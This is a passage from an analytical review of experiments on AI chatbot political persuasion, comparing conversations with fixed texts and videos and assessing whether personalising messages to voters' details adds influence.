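Sceptics can also point to a prediction that held up. *Misinformation reloaded?*, a 2023 commentary, called fears about generative AI and misinformation overblown. Meta later reported that AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms during the many elections of 2024.

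But novels and radio programmes can't adapt to a person's replies, and fact-checkers mostly examine public posts, not private chats. Past false alarms are therefore least informative about adaptive conversation, the feature in dispute. The telephone may be a better precedent, because it let a salesperson in an office hold dozens of conversations a day with strangers, many of whom learned to hang up. Simon and Altay themselves think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections but leaves room for subtler ones.

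### When a lower price becomes a difference in kind

Stafford accepts that dialogue persuades better than broadcasting. He thinks language models might change the scale of dialogue, because until now every persuasive conversation has needed a human persuader. Simon also says that persuasion is now "dirt cheap", at least in theory. People who think adaptive persuasion is new in kind stress the same combination of reach and responsiveness. The two sides largely agree about what has changed, but disagree about whether a change in quantity can be a change in kind.

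One argument is that lower cost can't make persuasion different in kind, because the voter can still object to a bad argument or end the conversation. The savings may also be smaller than they appear, since a campaign still has to pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate that a language model reduces the cost of persuading one voter by a quarter to a half once those payments are included. A campaign might save as much by using a better mailing list. The savings would be much larger if voters came to the chatbot on their own.

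The other answer is that conversation used to require a lot of human labor, which protected people from being persuaded this way on a large scale. Similarly, if police need a team of officers to follow one car, they will follow very few cars. With cheap trackers they could follow everyone, and most people would regard that as a different kind of policing, even though each car is watched no more closely than before.

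Suppose a doorstep conversation costs a campaign £10 and a chatbot conversation costs 10p. At £10, the campaign will probably talk only to undecided voters in close districts in the weeks before a vote. At 10p, it could talk to everyone all year, about parking permits as well as the congestion charge. On this view, persuasion becomes different in kind when a conversation with almost anyone costs less than the persuader expects to gain from it, because the persuader then has no reason to limit whom it talks to.

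A chatbot gives a campaign more control over what is said than it could get by hiring people. Even if a campaign could hire a million canvassers, they would improvise, forget their instructions and sometimes refuse to say things they didn't believe. With a chatbot, the campaign can rewrite one set of instructions in the morning and change every conversation by the afternoon.

Central control also makes a chatbot easier to investigate. A journalist could pose as a hundred different voters and compare what it told each one, but couldn't follow a thousand canvassers from door to door.

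Even if adaptive conversation only makes familiar persuasion cheaper, it may still do harm. Stafford himself cites the seventeenth-century religious wars as a reason to take new forms of persuasion seriously. Printed books persuaded people in much the same way as handwritten ones, but there were far more of them.

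## Whether a conversation persuades more than a fixed message

People on both sides of the argument tend to assume that a conversation persuades better than a fixed message. Rosenberg's argument about feedback loops depends on this assumption, and Stafford accepts it even though he sees chatbots as a continuation of older persuasion. Four sets of experiments have tested it by giving some people a chatbot and others a fixed message on the same issue. In two of them, the chatbot's effect was about 50% larger than the fixed message's. The other two found no clear difference. Differences in how much each group had to read may explain much of the disagreement between these results.

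### A chatbot against 200 words of text

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of these tests as part of their study of 19 language models and 707 British political issues. The study had 42,357 different participants across three rounds between December 2024 and May 2025. Its headline figure of 76,977 participants counts people once for each round they joined.

Most participants talked to a chatbot, because the researchers mainly wanted to compare models. The comparison with fixed messages relies on much smaller groups. About 1,500 people in the first round read a message written by GPT-4o, and 926 in the third round read one written by GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model.

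Each participant received one policy at random, such as allowing the police to use live facial recognition in public spaces. They rated from 0 to 100 whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences, then explained their view in writing. Next, they chatted with a model that argued for the policy, read a model's message in favour of it, or joined a comparison group. Most of the comparison group also chatted with a model, but about harmless subjects such as cats or office work, so the results don't just reflect the experience of talking to an AI. Everyone answered the same three questions again afterwards.

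The basic instructions were nearly the same in both formats. The model had to persuade the person to support the policy without revealing this aim. The fixed message had to be about 200 words, while conversations could run from two to ten turns. The chatbots also received one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or presenting evidence, but the models that wrote the fixed messages did not.

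| Model and issues | Effect of text | Effect of conversation | Gap in direct comparison | Gap as a share of the text's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10 issues | 6.05 points | 8.80 points | 2.94 points | 49% |
| GPT-4.5, 697 issues | 6.9 points | 10.5 points | 3.60 points | 52% |

For GPT-4o, the separate effects of the conversation and the fixed text differ by 2.75 points instead of 2.94, because the researchers calculated them only for people who also answered a follow-up survey. They describe GPT-4o's advantage as 41%, but 2.94 points is 49% of the text's 6.05-point effect. It would be 41% if the text had moved people by about 7 points. For GPT-4.5, the percentage and the points agree.

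Neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The data are compatible with a true gap of between 1.45 and 4.43 points for GPT-4o, and between 2.55 and 4.65 for GPT-4.5. About 3% of participants dropped out partway through, but the gaps barely change if we assume that none of them changed their minds. These gaps are in immediate effects, however. A month later, the effects of GPT-4o's conversation and text were almost equal, at 3.17 and 3.00 points.

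Being able to reply did not guarantee a chatbot an advantage over a fixed text. Six of the 13 models in the first round changed minds less in conversation than GPT-4o did with a fixed 200-word message, and the smallest model moved people by only 1.2 points. The effects of conversations with two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, which is about as large as the advantage of conversation with GPT-4.5 over that model's own text. A campaign might therefore gain as much by replacing a mediocre chatbot with a better one as by replacing its leaflets with a chatbot. Judged by the size of its effect, conversation looks like a useful improvement on short texts, but not a different order of influence.

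### Two experiments in which text did as well

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation. In May 2024 they recruited 1,862 Americans for an experiment on immigration and 1,819 for one on political topics in school classrooms. GPT-4 tried to move people away from the view they had started with, in one of four ways:

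- a single generic message, for which GPT-4 knew nothing about the person's background
- a single microtargeted message, for which GPT-4 saw the person's age, religion, income, party and other details
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which GPT-4 offered no new arguments and asked questions that might help people find their own reasons to change their minds.

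The comparison groups chatted or read about board games.

The researchers expected the effects to increase in the order of that list. Instead, the treatments generally moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither microtargeting nor conversation clearly improved on the generic message. The motivational interview tended to do worst, and on immigration it had no reliable effect. This counts against the idea that responsiveness persuades by itself, because the interview relied most heavily on what people said about themselves.

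GPT-4 also saw people's personal details in both kinds of conversation, so the microtargeted message is a better comparison for them than the generic message. GPT-4 had the same details when it wrote the microtargeted message, but the person could not reply. The microtargeted message did about as well as the direct conversation.

Argyle and colleagues also checked whether participants received similar arguments in the different formats. They had GPT-4o write a one-sentence summary of the main argument each participant received, and the summaries overlapped heavily between groups. So the experiment came close to testing whether the same argument works better in a conversation than in one message, and the argument seemed to work about equally well in both.

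Conversation did have an advantage in the schools experiment, where both kinds of conversation made people more willing to respect their opponents and see them as reasonable, while the single messages had no reliable effect. The researchers suspect this happened because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance in those conversations. Neither kind of conversation reliably increased respect for opponents in the immigration experiment.

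Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, controlled the content of the messages more tightly. Walter wrote one list of arguments meant to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale on whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. About 280 people read the list. A similar number chatted with GPT-4o, which had the list. The rest chatted with another participant, who had the list and could earn a $1 bonus for persuading them.

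Polarisation (how far people were from the middle of the scale) fell by about 10 percentage points in each group, with no significant differences between groups. Human conversation did no better than the list either, which also counts against the older idea that talking to someone is always the best way to persuade them. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, though, and skilled canvassers might have done better.

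This is probably the fairest of the four comparisons, because people who read the list had all the arguments the chatbot started with. If anything, the chatbot had an advantage, because it knew which side each person was on, while readers had to pick out the arguments that applied to them from a list covering both sides. People enjoyed the chatbot more than the other formats and felt that it dealt better with their concerns. But neither their enjoyment nor their sense that it had addressed their concerns predicted a change of mind once Walter controlled for how much they had learned and how far they trusted the source. These are correlations, so they don't prove that addressing concerns has no effect.

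Everyone in this experiment received some form of persuasion, so part of the fall in polarisation might have happened anyway. For example, people at either end of a scale can only move inwards. That should affect all three groups alike, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

In Walter's earlier experiment, on American support for Ukraine, the chatbot reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points compared with a neutral chatbot. But the neutral chatbot had instructions to make people more confident in the view they already held, which may have increased the difference. The experiment did not include a fixed text.

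### Chatbots against a campaign video

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with something closer to an ordinary campaign advertisement. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants, but only one issue in the first experiment allows a direct comparison. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that American states charge their own residents. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for the policy, others chatted with one of four models, and a comparison group watched a video unrelated to politics.

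The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. All four models did better than the video, ranging from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. The chatbots' average advantage of 6.8 points is again about half of the video's effect.

These effects look much larger than those in the British study, but the two studies used different measures. Chen and colleagues asked people to choose from five levels of agreement, then counted how many expressed any support. Someone who moves from neutral to mild agreement counts the same as someone who moves from strong opposition to strong support. On a scale from 0 to 100, each step between levels is worth 25 points, so if 20.3% of people moved up one step and nobody else moved, the average would rise by only about 5 points.

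The researchers had planned a second comparison, on raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video. They substituted the effect of a similar advertisement in an earlier study, which was 9.7 percentage points, or 5.9 after adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, so their advantage is about 40% without the adjustment and 130% with it. This comparison is therefore much less reliable than the one on college fees.

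In the earlier study, an older model had persuaded people about as well as campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better models. They may be right, but the chatbots also said far more than the person in the video. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant wrote 68. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, the person in the video would have spoken 75 to 150 words, about an eighth to a quarter as many as the chatbot wrote.

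### Why the results might differ

The four sets of experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why only two of them favoured conversation.

| Experiment | Conversation | Fixed message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | About nine chatbot messages | 200-word text | 8.8 points for conversation, 6.1 for text |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | About seven chatbot messages | 200-word text | 10.5 points for conversation, 6.9 for text |
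| Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4 | Six turns, lasting a few minutes at most | One message | No clear difference |
| Walter, GPT-4o | Live chat using a list of arguments | The same list | No significant difference |
| Chen and colleagues, four models | 614 chatbot words in the median conversation | Video of 30–60 seconds | Support up 20.3 points after chats, 13.5 after the video |

The quality of the models doesn't explain the pattern well. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-4, which is older than the models in the two studies that favoured conversation. But in the second round of the British study, the even older GPT-3.5 moved people by 8.5 points in conversation, as far as GPT-4o did. Walter used GPT-4o and still found no advantage for conversation over text. Hackenburg and colleagues do suggest, however, that conversation may gain more than fixed messages as models grow.

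The issues may matter more. Immigration and classroom politics are among the most divisive subjects in the United States, whereas the British researchers chose their first ten policies partly because public support for them was moderate. If people have firm opinions, neither format may move them far, so the difference between the formats would be small. But college fees for illegal immigrants are divisive too, and the chatbots were clearly more persuasive than the video on that issue.

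Argyle and colleagues mostly argued against people's existing views, while the British study included many people who already agreed with the policy and had less room to move towards it. The British conversations moved people who initially disagreed by an average of 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for everyone. On that basis, the American effects should have been larger than the British ones, but they were much smaller.

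The number of turns was similar, at six in the American experiments and an average of seven in the British ones. Extra turns also don't seem to help by themselves. In the British study, chatbots told to listen first and argue later had conversations with the most turns, but they persuaded people less than chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible.

The smaller studies may also have missed a real difference. **Statistical power** is an experiment's chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and it increases with the number of participants. Argyle and colleagues had about 300 people in each group, and calculate that they could reliably detect a difference of 2 points, and probably one slightly smaller. If conversation always added 3 points to the effect of a text, they should have detected it.

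But conversation might multiply the effect of a text instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Suppose it always increases the effect by half. If a text moves people by 6 points, a conversation would move them by 9, a gap of 3 points. If a text moves people by only 3 points, the gap would be 1.5 points, which is at the limit of what Argyle and colleagues could detect. Hackenburg and colleagues say their result "contrasts sharply" with those of smaller studies such as Argyle and colleagues', but both results could be right if conversation multiplies the effect.

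Walter's groups were slightly smaller. If people's answers varied as much as they did in the last round of the British study, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 2 points between two groups of 280. Walter's result is therefore evidence against a large advantage for conversation, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

### Many words against few

Unequal length may explain more than any of these differences. In both studies that favoured conversation, people who chatted received much more material than people who did not. The British conversations took roughly nine times as long as reading the text, and GPT-4o sent about nine messages in each. Even at 50 words each, those messages would total about 450 words, more than twice the length of the text. In the American study of college fees, the chatbots probably used several times as many words as the video.

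The gap between conversations and fixed messages disappeared in studies where their content was more alike. Walter used the same list of arguments in every format. Argyle and colleagues found that their messages and conversations made much the same case, and their conversations lasted a few minutes at most. When a conversation persuades more than a text, the reason may therefore often be that it contains more words.

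The contest between chatbots and elite debaters supports this explanation. Limits on length and speed reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, even though it could still answer objections. That reduction is larger than either of the gaps between conversation and text in the British study. However, a longer leaflet might not have the same effect, because people might not read it.

Some invented figures show why the usual comparison can't settle the matter. Suppose a campaign for the congestion charge tests a short text, a long text, a short conversation and a long conversation. The table shows how many points each would move people under three explanations.

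| Explanation | 200-word text | 600-word text | 200-word conversation | 600-word conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More words persuade people | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Conversation persuades people | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| More words persuade people, but only in conversation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Under all three explanations, a researcher who compares only the short text with the long conversation will find 6 points for the text and 9 for the conversation. The predictions differ only in the middle two columns, which neither the British study nor the study of college fees measured. The campaign could match its chatbot with a longer leaflet if the first explanation is right, but not if either of the others is.

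Conversation may be a good way to get people to read more, so the difference in length is not only a flaw in the comparison. The retired voter would probably throw away a 600-word leaflet about the congestion charge, but she might read 600 words from a chatbot if she asked about hospital trips, then about who pays for the exemption, and got short, relevant answers. People in the British study could stop after two turns and still receive their basic fee, but they stayed for an average of seven.

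Whether researchers should make the lengths equal therefore depends on what they want to know. A campaign choosing between a short leaflet and a chatbot wants to know which will change more minds, even if the chatbot does so because people read more of it. The unequal comparison suits this purpose, provided that people outside a paid study would talk to the chatbot for as long. But someone who wants to know whether conversation works by a different mechanism needs to compare it with a fixed message that gives readers just as much information.

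It is hard to compare a conversation and a fixed message on equal terms. Researchers could limit the chatbot to 200 words, but over seven turns that would leave fewer than 30 words per reply, barely enough to answer an objection. They could instead give readers a longer text, but some would skim it. Giving both groups the same amount of time would not equalize the number of words they read, because people in a conversation spend part of their time typing.

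If a researcher writes 600 words of general argument, the text may persuade less than the chatbot because its arguments are worse. A better method would be to turn everything the chatbot told one voter into an article for another. This form of yoked control avoids confusing the second voter with answers to questions she didn't ask. She would get the same facts in about the same number of words, but in an order and with an emphasis that suited the first voter. If she changed her mind as much as the first voter did, the chatbot's responses to the first voter's objections would have added little.

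Even that comparison would not account for the fact that a person in a conversation has to put her own thoughts into words. Someone who types an objection may notice that it is weaker than she thought, even if no one answers it. Researchers could test this by asking readers to type their objections in a box under the article, without sending a reply. If these readers were persuaded as much as the people who talked to the chatbot, the chatbot's advantage would come from the writing. If the chatbot still persuaded people more, with the words, the facts and the writing all equal, its answers would be the most likely reason.

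## Whether fitting the message to the person adds influence

A chatbot can tailor its argument to a voter by reading what she types, and a campaign that knows her age, party or personality can tailor a message to her before any conversation. Many people who warn about AI persuasion assume that such knowledge makes messages much more persuasive and that language models will lower the cost of using it. Researchers began testing whether tailoring adds influence long before chatbots could argue, and in most of the political experiments it has added little.

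### When tailoring can help

Tailoring adds influence only if different people respond best to different messages and the persuader can predict who responds to what. Suppose the campaign for the congestion charge has two leaflets, one promising faster journeys and the other cheaper buses. Half the voters drive and half take the bus. These invented figures show how many points each leaflet would move each group.

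| Group | Faster journeys | Cheaper buses |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 8 | 2 |
| Bus passengers | 2 | 8 |

If a campaign sends everyone the same leaflet, average opinion moves by 5 points, whichever leaflet it picks. If it sends each group the leaflet that suits that group, average opinion moves by 8 points, so tailoring adds 3 points, or 60%.

Now suppose the figures look like this instead.

| Group | Faster journeys | Cheaper buses |
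|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 6 | 3 |
| Bus passengers | 9 | 4 |

Bus passengers are still easier to persuade than drivers. But the leaflet about faster journeys works best on both groups, so knowing who drives doesn't help the campaign choose a message. It should send that leaflet to everyone, for an average of 7.5 points.

The gain from tailoring is the average effect when each group gets its own best message, minus the average effect of the best single message. It is 8 − 5 = 3 points with the first set of figures and 7.5 − 7.5 = 0 with the second. Political messages may often be closer to the second case. Hackenburg and Margetts cite several studies in which such messages moved people of different backgrounds in broadly similar ways.

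Data about voters can be useful even when it can't improve the message. A campaign that can afford to reach only half the electorate could send its leaflet only to bus passengers and move each reader by 9 points instead of 7.5. This gain comes from choosing whom to reach, not from fitting the argument to the person. Such targeting also makes a campaign's effect harder to measure. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) points out that studies of online advertising have often found no average effect but neglected the subgroups that campaigns targeted.

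The gain from tailoring depends as much on how well a campaign can predict each person's response as on how much people differ. With the first set of figures, a campaign whose data is right about three voters in four would move opinion by 6.5 points, and its gain from tailoring would be half what it would be with perfect data. If the data is no better than chance, there is no gain.

Tailoring can even move opinion less than sending everyone the same message, if that message is better overall. Suppose a campaign targets equal numbers of drivers and bus passengers. A leaflet about faster journeys moves drivers by 7 points and bus passengers by 5, while one about cheaper buses moves drivers by 5 and bus passengers by 6. Sending everyone the leaflet about faster journeys moves opinion by 6 points on average, and perfect tailoring moves it by 6.5. But if the campaign's data is right only 60% of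 the time, tailoring moves it by 5.9.

The choice of comparison can therefore make tailoring look better than it is. In the first set of figures, well-matched leaflets beat badly matched ones by 6 points, but they beat the best general leaflet by only 3. The 3 points are the true gain, because a campaign that gave up tailoring would send everyone its best general leaflet, not badly matched ones.

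### Personality on Facebook

The best-known test of personality targeting is a 2017 study by the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues. Facebook didn't let advertisers select extraverts directly, but advertisers could select people by the pages they had liked, which tend to differ between extraverts and introverts. The researchers used this to match advertisements to people's extraversion or openness to new experiences. Matched advertisements drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than the others. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* notes that the experiment involved over 3.5 million people and treats it as a sign of how others could exploit knowledge of someone's personality.

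Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the experiment by Matz and colleagues was not properly randomised. Advertisers on Facebook choose an audience, but the software selects which members of it see each advertisement, favouring those predicted to respond. Two advertisements aimed at the same extraverts may therefore reach different extraverts. If the software showed the matched advertisement to keener shoppers, that advertisement would sell more even if its wording made no difference. Matz and colleagues replied that the software was highly unlikely to explain their results.

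The size of the study doesn't settle the dispute, because having millions of participants makes a chance result less likely but doesn't correct for a system that shows different advertisements to different kinds of people. The study also measured clicks and sales, and people may be easier to nudge towards a product than towards a political opinion.

Tappin and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by controlling who saw which advertisements in survey experiments on American policy issues. They tested a set of advertisements on a sample of people, then used machine learning on the results to choose the advertisement likely to work best on each new participant. When all the advertisements addressed the same policy, this method beat two other ways of choosing them by an average of 70% or more.

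That is probably the best evidence that microtargeting can work, because the researchers measured people's responses instead of guessing them. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies they tested, and matching on more than one trait did not increase it. A campaign would also have to repeat the testing for each new issue. Language models seem to offer a way around this, because they can write for a pensioner or a young Democrat without any testing, but their guesses about what will persuade each person may be wrong.

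### Messages written by language models

Hackenburg and Margetts tested messages written by GPT-4 on four American policy issues. The table shows how far correctly targeted, wrongly targeted and untargeted messages moved opinion compared with no message.

| Issue | Correctly targeted | Wrongly targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 points | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
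| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

The untargeted messages did best on average, though their lead over the correctly targeted ones could be due to chance. On sanctions and NATO, the lead was unlikely to be due to chance. Argyle and colleagues' microtargeted messages also did no better than their generic one.

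The NATO result shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. Correctly targeted messages beat wrongly targeted ones by 4.7 points, so an experiment with only those two groups would have made tailoring look effective. Yet a campaign would have done better by giving GPT-4 no information about its readers.

Messages based on nine details about the reader did no better than messages based on one. Each extra detail changed the effect by 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. No single detail, such as age or political party, was more useful than the others.

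Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The most persuasive arguments on these issues may appeal to almost everyone. GPT-4's output may also reflect mistakes about what particular groups believe. Or its training may have reduced each group to a single typical opinion, so that it writes for a stereotypical Democrat instead of the variety of real ones. The explanation matters for predictions about AI because better models could correct mistakes about what people believe, but no model can gain much from tailoring if people respond to the same arguments.

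Hackenburg and Margetts asked readers what kind of person would find the message persuasive. Those who read a correctly tailored message were about 4 percentage points more likely to say someone somewhat like themselves, and 3 points more likely to suspect that an AI had written it. So a message can seem slightly better suited to a person without being more persuasive.

This may explain why other researchers have reached more favourable conclusions. In four studies, Simchon and colleagues (2024) found a small but consistent advantage for political advertisements that matched people's personalities, and showed that generative AI could automate the matching. Their paper, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, estimates that better matching would persuade about 2,490 more people out of every 100,000, and that going from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more.

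But participants in those studies rated how persuasive the advertisements were, and the estimate counts people as persuaded if their rating is above the midpoint of a five-point scale. Someone can call an advertisement persuasive without changing her opinion. The larger figure also matters little in practice, since no campaign would deliberately send everyone the worst-matched advertisement. In 2024, Matz and other colleagues also reported that people rated ChatGPT's messages as more persuasive when they fitted the reader's psychological profile.

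The two lines of research also used different information about people. Hackenburg and Margetts used facts such as age and party, while the more favourable studies mostly used personality and values. Personality may better predict which arguments move someone, but a fair test would measure changes of opinion and compare tailored messages with a strong general one.

Whatever its size, the advantage of matching a message to someone's personality seems to persist when people are warned about it. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people political advertisements with pop-ups about potential targeting. The matched advertisements remained more persuasive. If that holds outside experiments, telling voters that a leaflet suits their personality will not be enough to protect them from its influence.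 The study used fixed advertisements, though, so chatbots did not introduce this weakness in people's defences.

### Giving a chatbot the person's details

Even without personal data, a chatbot can learn about a voter from what she types and adapt to her. An experiment that gives personal data to only some chatbots therefore measures how much the data adds to that adaptation. That measure is narrower than the one from tests of personalised leaflets, because a leaflet can't adapt as she reads it.

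Hackenburg and colleagues found that it added very little. They tried three methods in their large British study:

- They added the person's initial rating and her written explanation of it to the model's instructions.
- They trained models further on earlier conversations, together with each participant's views and nine other details, such as age, gender and party.
- They used all this information to train a separate model, which predicted how persuasive each possible reply would be and chose the best one.

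Personalisation increased the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points across all methods and rounds, though the data are compatible with an increase of 0.22 to 0.64. No personalisation method added more than 1 point in any round. The average conversation moved people by more than 9 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive, roughly five times the gain from personalisation.

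Fitting the message to the person probably adds a little influence, which could matter in a close election if a campaign could reach enough people. But such a small gain gives little support to the fear that chatbots are persuasive because they use personal data.

Chatbots may still gain something from knowing the person. Much of the data consisted of what participants thought about the issue and why, which they could tell any of the chatbots in their first message, so the data may have added little. The researchers also didn't test a chatbot that had read a year of a voter's messages and knew things she would never think to mention.

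Some experiments have credited personalisation with effects it may not have had. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three experiments in which Lin and colleagues had chatbots tailor political arguments to people's stated preferences. When they compared the conversations afterwards, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. They then ran a fourth experiment that included a group with no personalised replies, and found no significant difference. The earlier comparison could not show what caused the effect, because a chatbot may personalise more with people who say more about themselves, and those people may also be more open to persuasion. Yazan and colleagues add that Costello and colleagues personalised every treatment conversation in an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, so there is no way to tell how much personalisation contributed.

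### What the 81% figure compares

The most striking evidence that personalisation makes chatbots more persuasive comes from Salvi and colleagues, who ran 600 short online debates with 900 people. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4 and was assigned a side on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each debate took about ten minutes, with opening arguments, replies and conclusions. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

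People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal details had 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated humans who had no such details. This figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data, though commentators often quote it as the gain from personalisation.

An 81% rise in odds also doesn't mean that 81% more people changed their minds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 40 people in 100 agreed with their opponent after debating a human without personal details. The odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Increasing them by 81.2% gives 1.21, which is about 55 people in 100. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for all four groups.

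| Opponent | Change in odds | People agreeing, if the baseline is 40 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human without personal details | (baseline) | 40 |
| Human with personal details | −15.7% | 36 |
| GPT-4 without personal details | +21.9% | 45 |
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | 55 |

In this illustration, personalisation accounts for the rise from 45 to 55. The odds were about 49% higher when GPT-4 had the personal details than when it did not. Salvi and colleagues tested this comparison directly and found that chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 4% of the time. Neither humans with the details nor GPT-4 without them differed reliably from the baseline.

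Salvi and colleagues found a large benefit from personalisation, but only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. In groups that small, only a large difference can be statistically significant, so significant results tend to overestimate the true effect. The British study had tens of thousands of participants and found a far smaller benefit, even though its chatbots knew more about people's views on the issue.

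Differences in how much the AI could write might explain part of the gap between the experiments. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. If there is room for only one argument, choosing the right one for the person matters a lot. A chatbot that can make 20 points in a longer conversation may include the right one anyway. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Hackenburg and Margetts's results count somewhat against it, because their messages were also short and targeting didn't help.

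The debate format may also have mattered. Most participants became more convinced of the side they had to defend, as people often do after arguing for something. Only those who debated personalised GPT-4 did not show this tendency, so part of its advantage may have come from preventing people from persuading themselves. On topics where people held strong opinions, its advantage over human debaters was not statistically reliable.

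### Wrong guesses and awkward references

Experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) suggest that a poor fit can reduce a message's influence more than a good fit increases it. Americans were asked to divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities, each with a short social media post written by a person or by GPT-4.5. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited a very different person. For example, a religious, right-leaning older man would also see a post for young, left-leaning women who weren't religious.

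In the first experiment, with 658 participants, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly personalised posts raised less. In the second, with 642 participants, personalised posts attracted 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly personalised ones. The difference was reliable but tiny, about a quarter of a cent per post.

The researchers used the same AI-written posts in both experiments, so better AI writing can't explain why personalisation helped only in the second. Behavioural scientists wrote the human posts in the first experiment for many kinds of reader, whereas members of the public wrote those in the second for people like themselves and competed for a cash prize. The members of the public may have been better at guessing what would persuade their own group. But the researchers found no clear sign that personalisation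 worked better for human writers than for GPT-4.5, and chance could also explain the difference between the two results.

Wrong personalisation had a more consistent effect on how people judged the AI's posts. In both experiments, people rated these posts as less persuasive when they were personalised for someone else, but gave generic and correctly personalised posts almost the same ratings. The human-written posts got similar ratings whether or not they fitted the reader. Perhaps GPT-4.5 relied more on the profile than the human writers did, which made its mistakes more obvious. However, the wrong profiles were almost complete opposites of the readers, while the errors in a real campaign's data might be as small as a wrong age or an old address.

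The kind of information may matter as well. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that tailoring a message to someone's age won't persuade her if she doesn't consider her age important, and that tailoring should draw on deeper traits and beliefs. *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with 813 people in China, who discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek. For one group, the chatbot had no information about the participants. For the other groups, it had their demographic details, how risky they considered the food, or both.

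Attitudes improved in all four groups, by an average of 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. Only the chatbot given both kinds of information did better than the generic one, by about 0.19 points. Tailoring to beliefs about risk was therefore not enough on its own, which fits poorly with the view that deeper information matters most. The benefit was clearest among the 257 people who were already less worried about the food. It was unreliable among the other 556, whom a campaign would most want to persuade.

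This is weak evidence for combining the two kinds of information. Xi and colleagues made three comparisons with the generic chatbot. Only one showed an effect, and it would not pass a stricter test that accounted for making three comparisons. Even the generic chatbot was somewhat personal, because everyone began by telling the chatbot their main concern about the food, and all four versions could address it.

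A chatbot can also visibly tailor its message to a person without changing its argument. Yazan and colleagues told 407 people in Britain about a fictional city whose experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same counterarguments with everyone, but for some people it explained them in terms of their job, studies or hobbies, and told them so. The researchers also varied whether the assistant was neutral or warm, with praise and emojis.

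The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. References to people's backgrounds weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and so did warmth. An assistant with both features reduced confidence about as much as the plain one. Neither feature, alone or combined, detectably changed what people decided. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

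The analogies may have annoyed people or made the attempt to persuade them more obvious. They also added about 21 words to each answer that weren't about the budget, which may have diluted the argument. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the harm from background references was no longer statistically reliable. The study tested fitting the presentation to the person, not fitting the argument. For example, a chatbot could explain a congestion charge to a retired nurse by comparing it to hospital triage without addressing her worry about getting to appointments.

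### Updating the fit over time

Health researchers have studied tailored messages since at least the 1980s. They have also asked whether dynamic tailoring, which keeps updating the messages to fit the person, works better than static tailoring, a question most political experiments leave out. For example, if a smoker has gone from 20 cigarettes a day to five, a dynamic programme might send a message about the last five.

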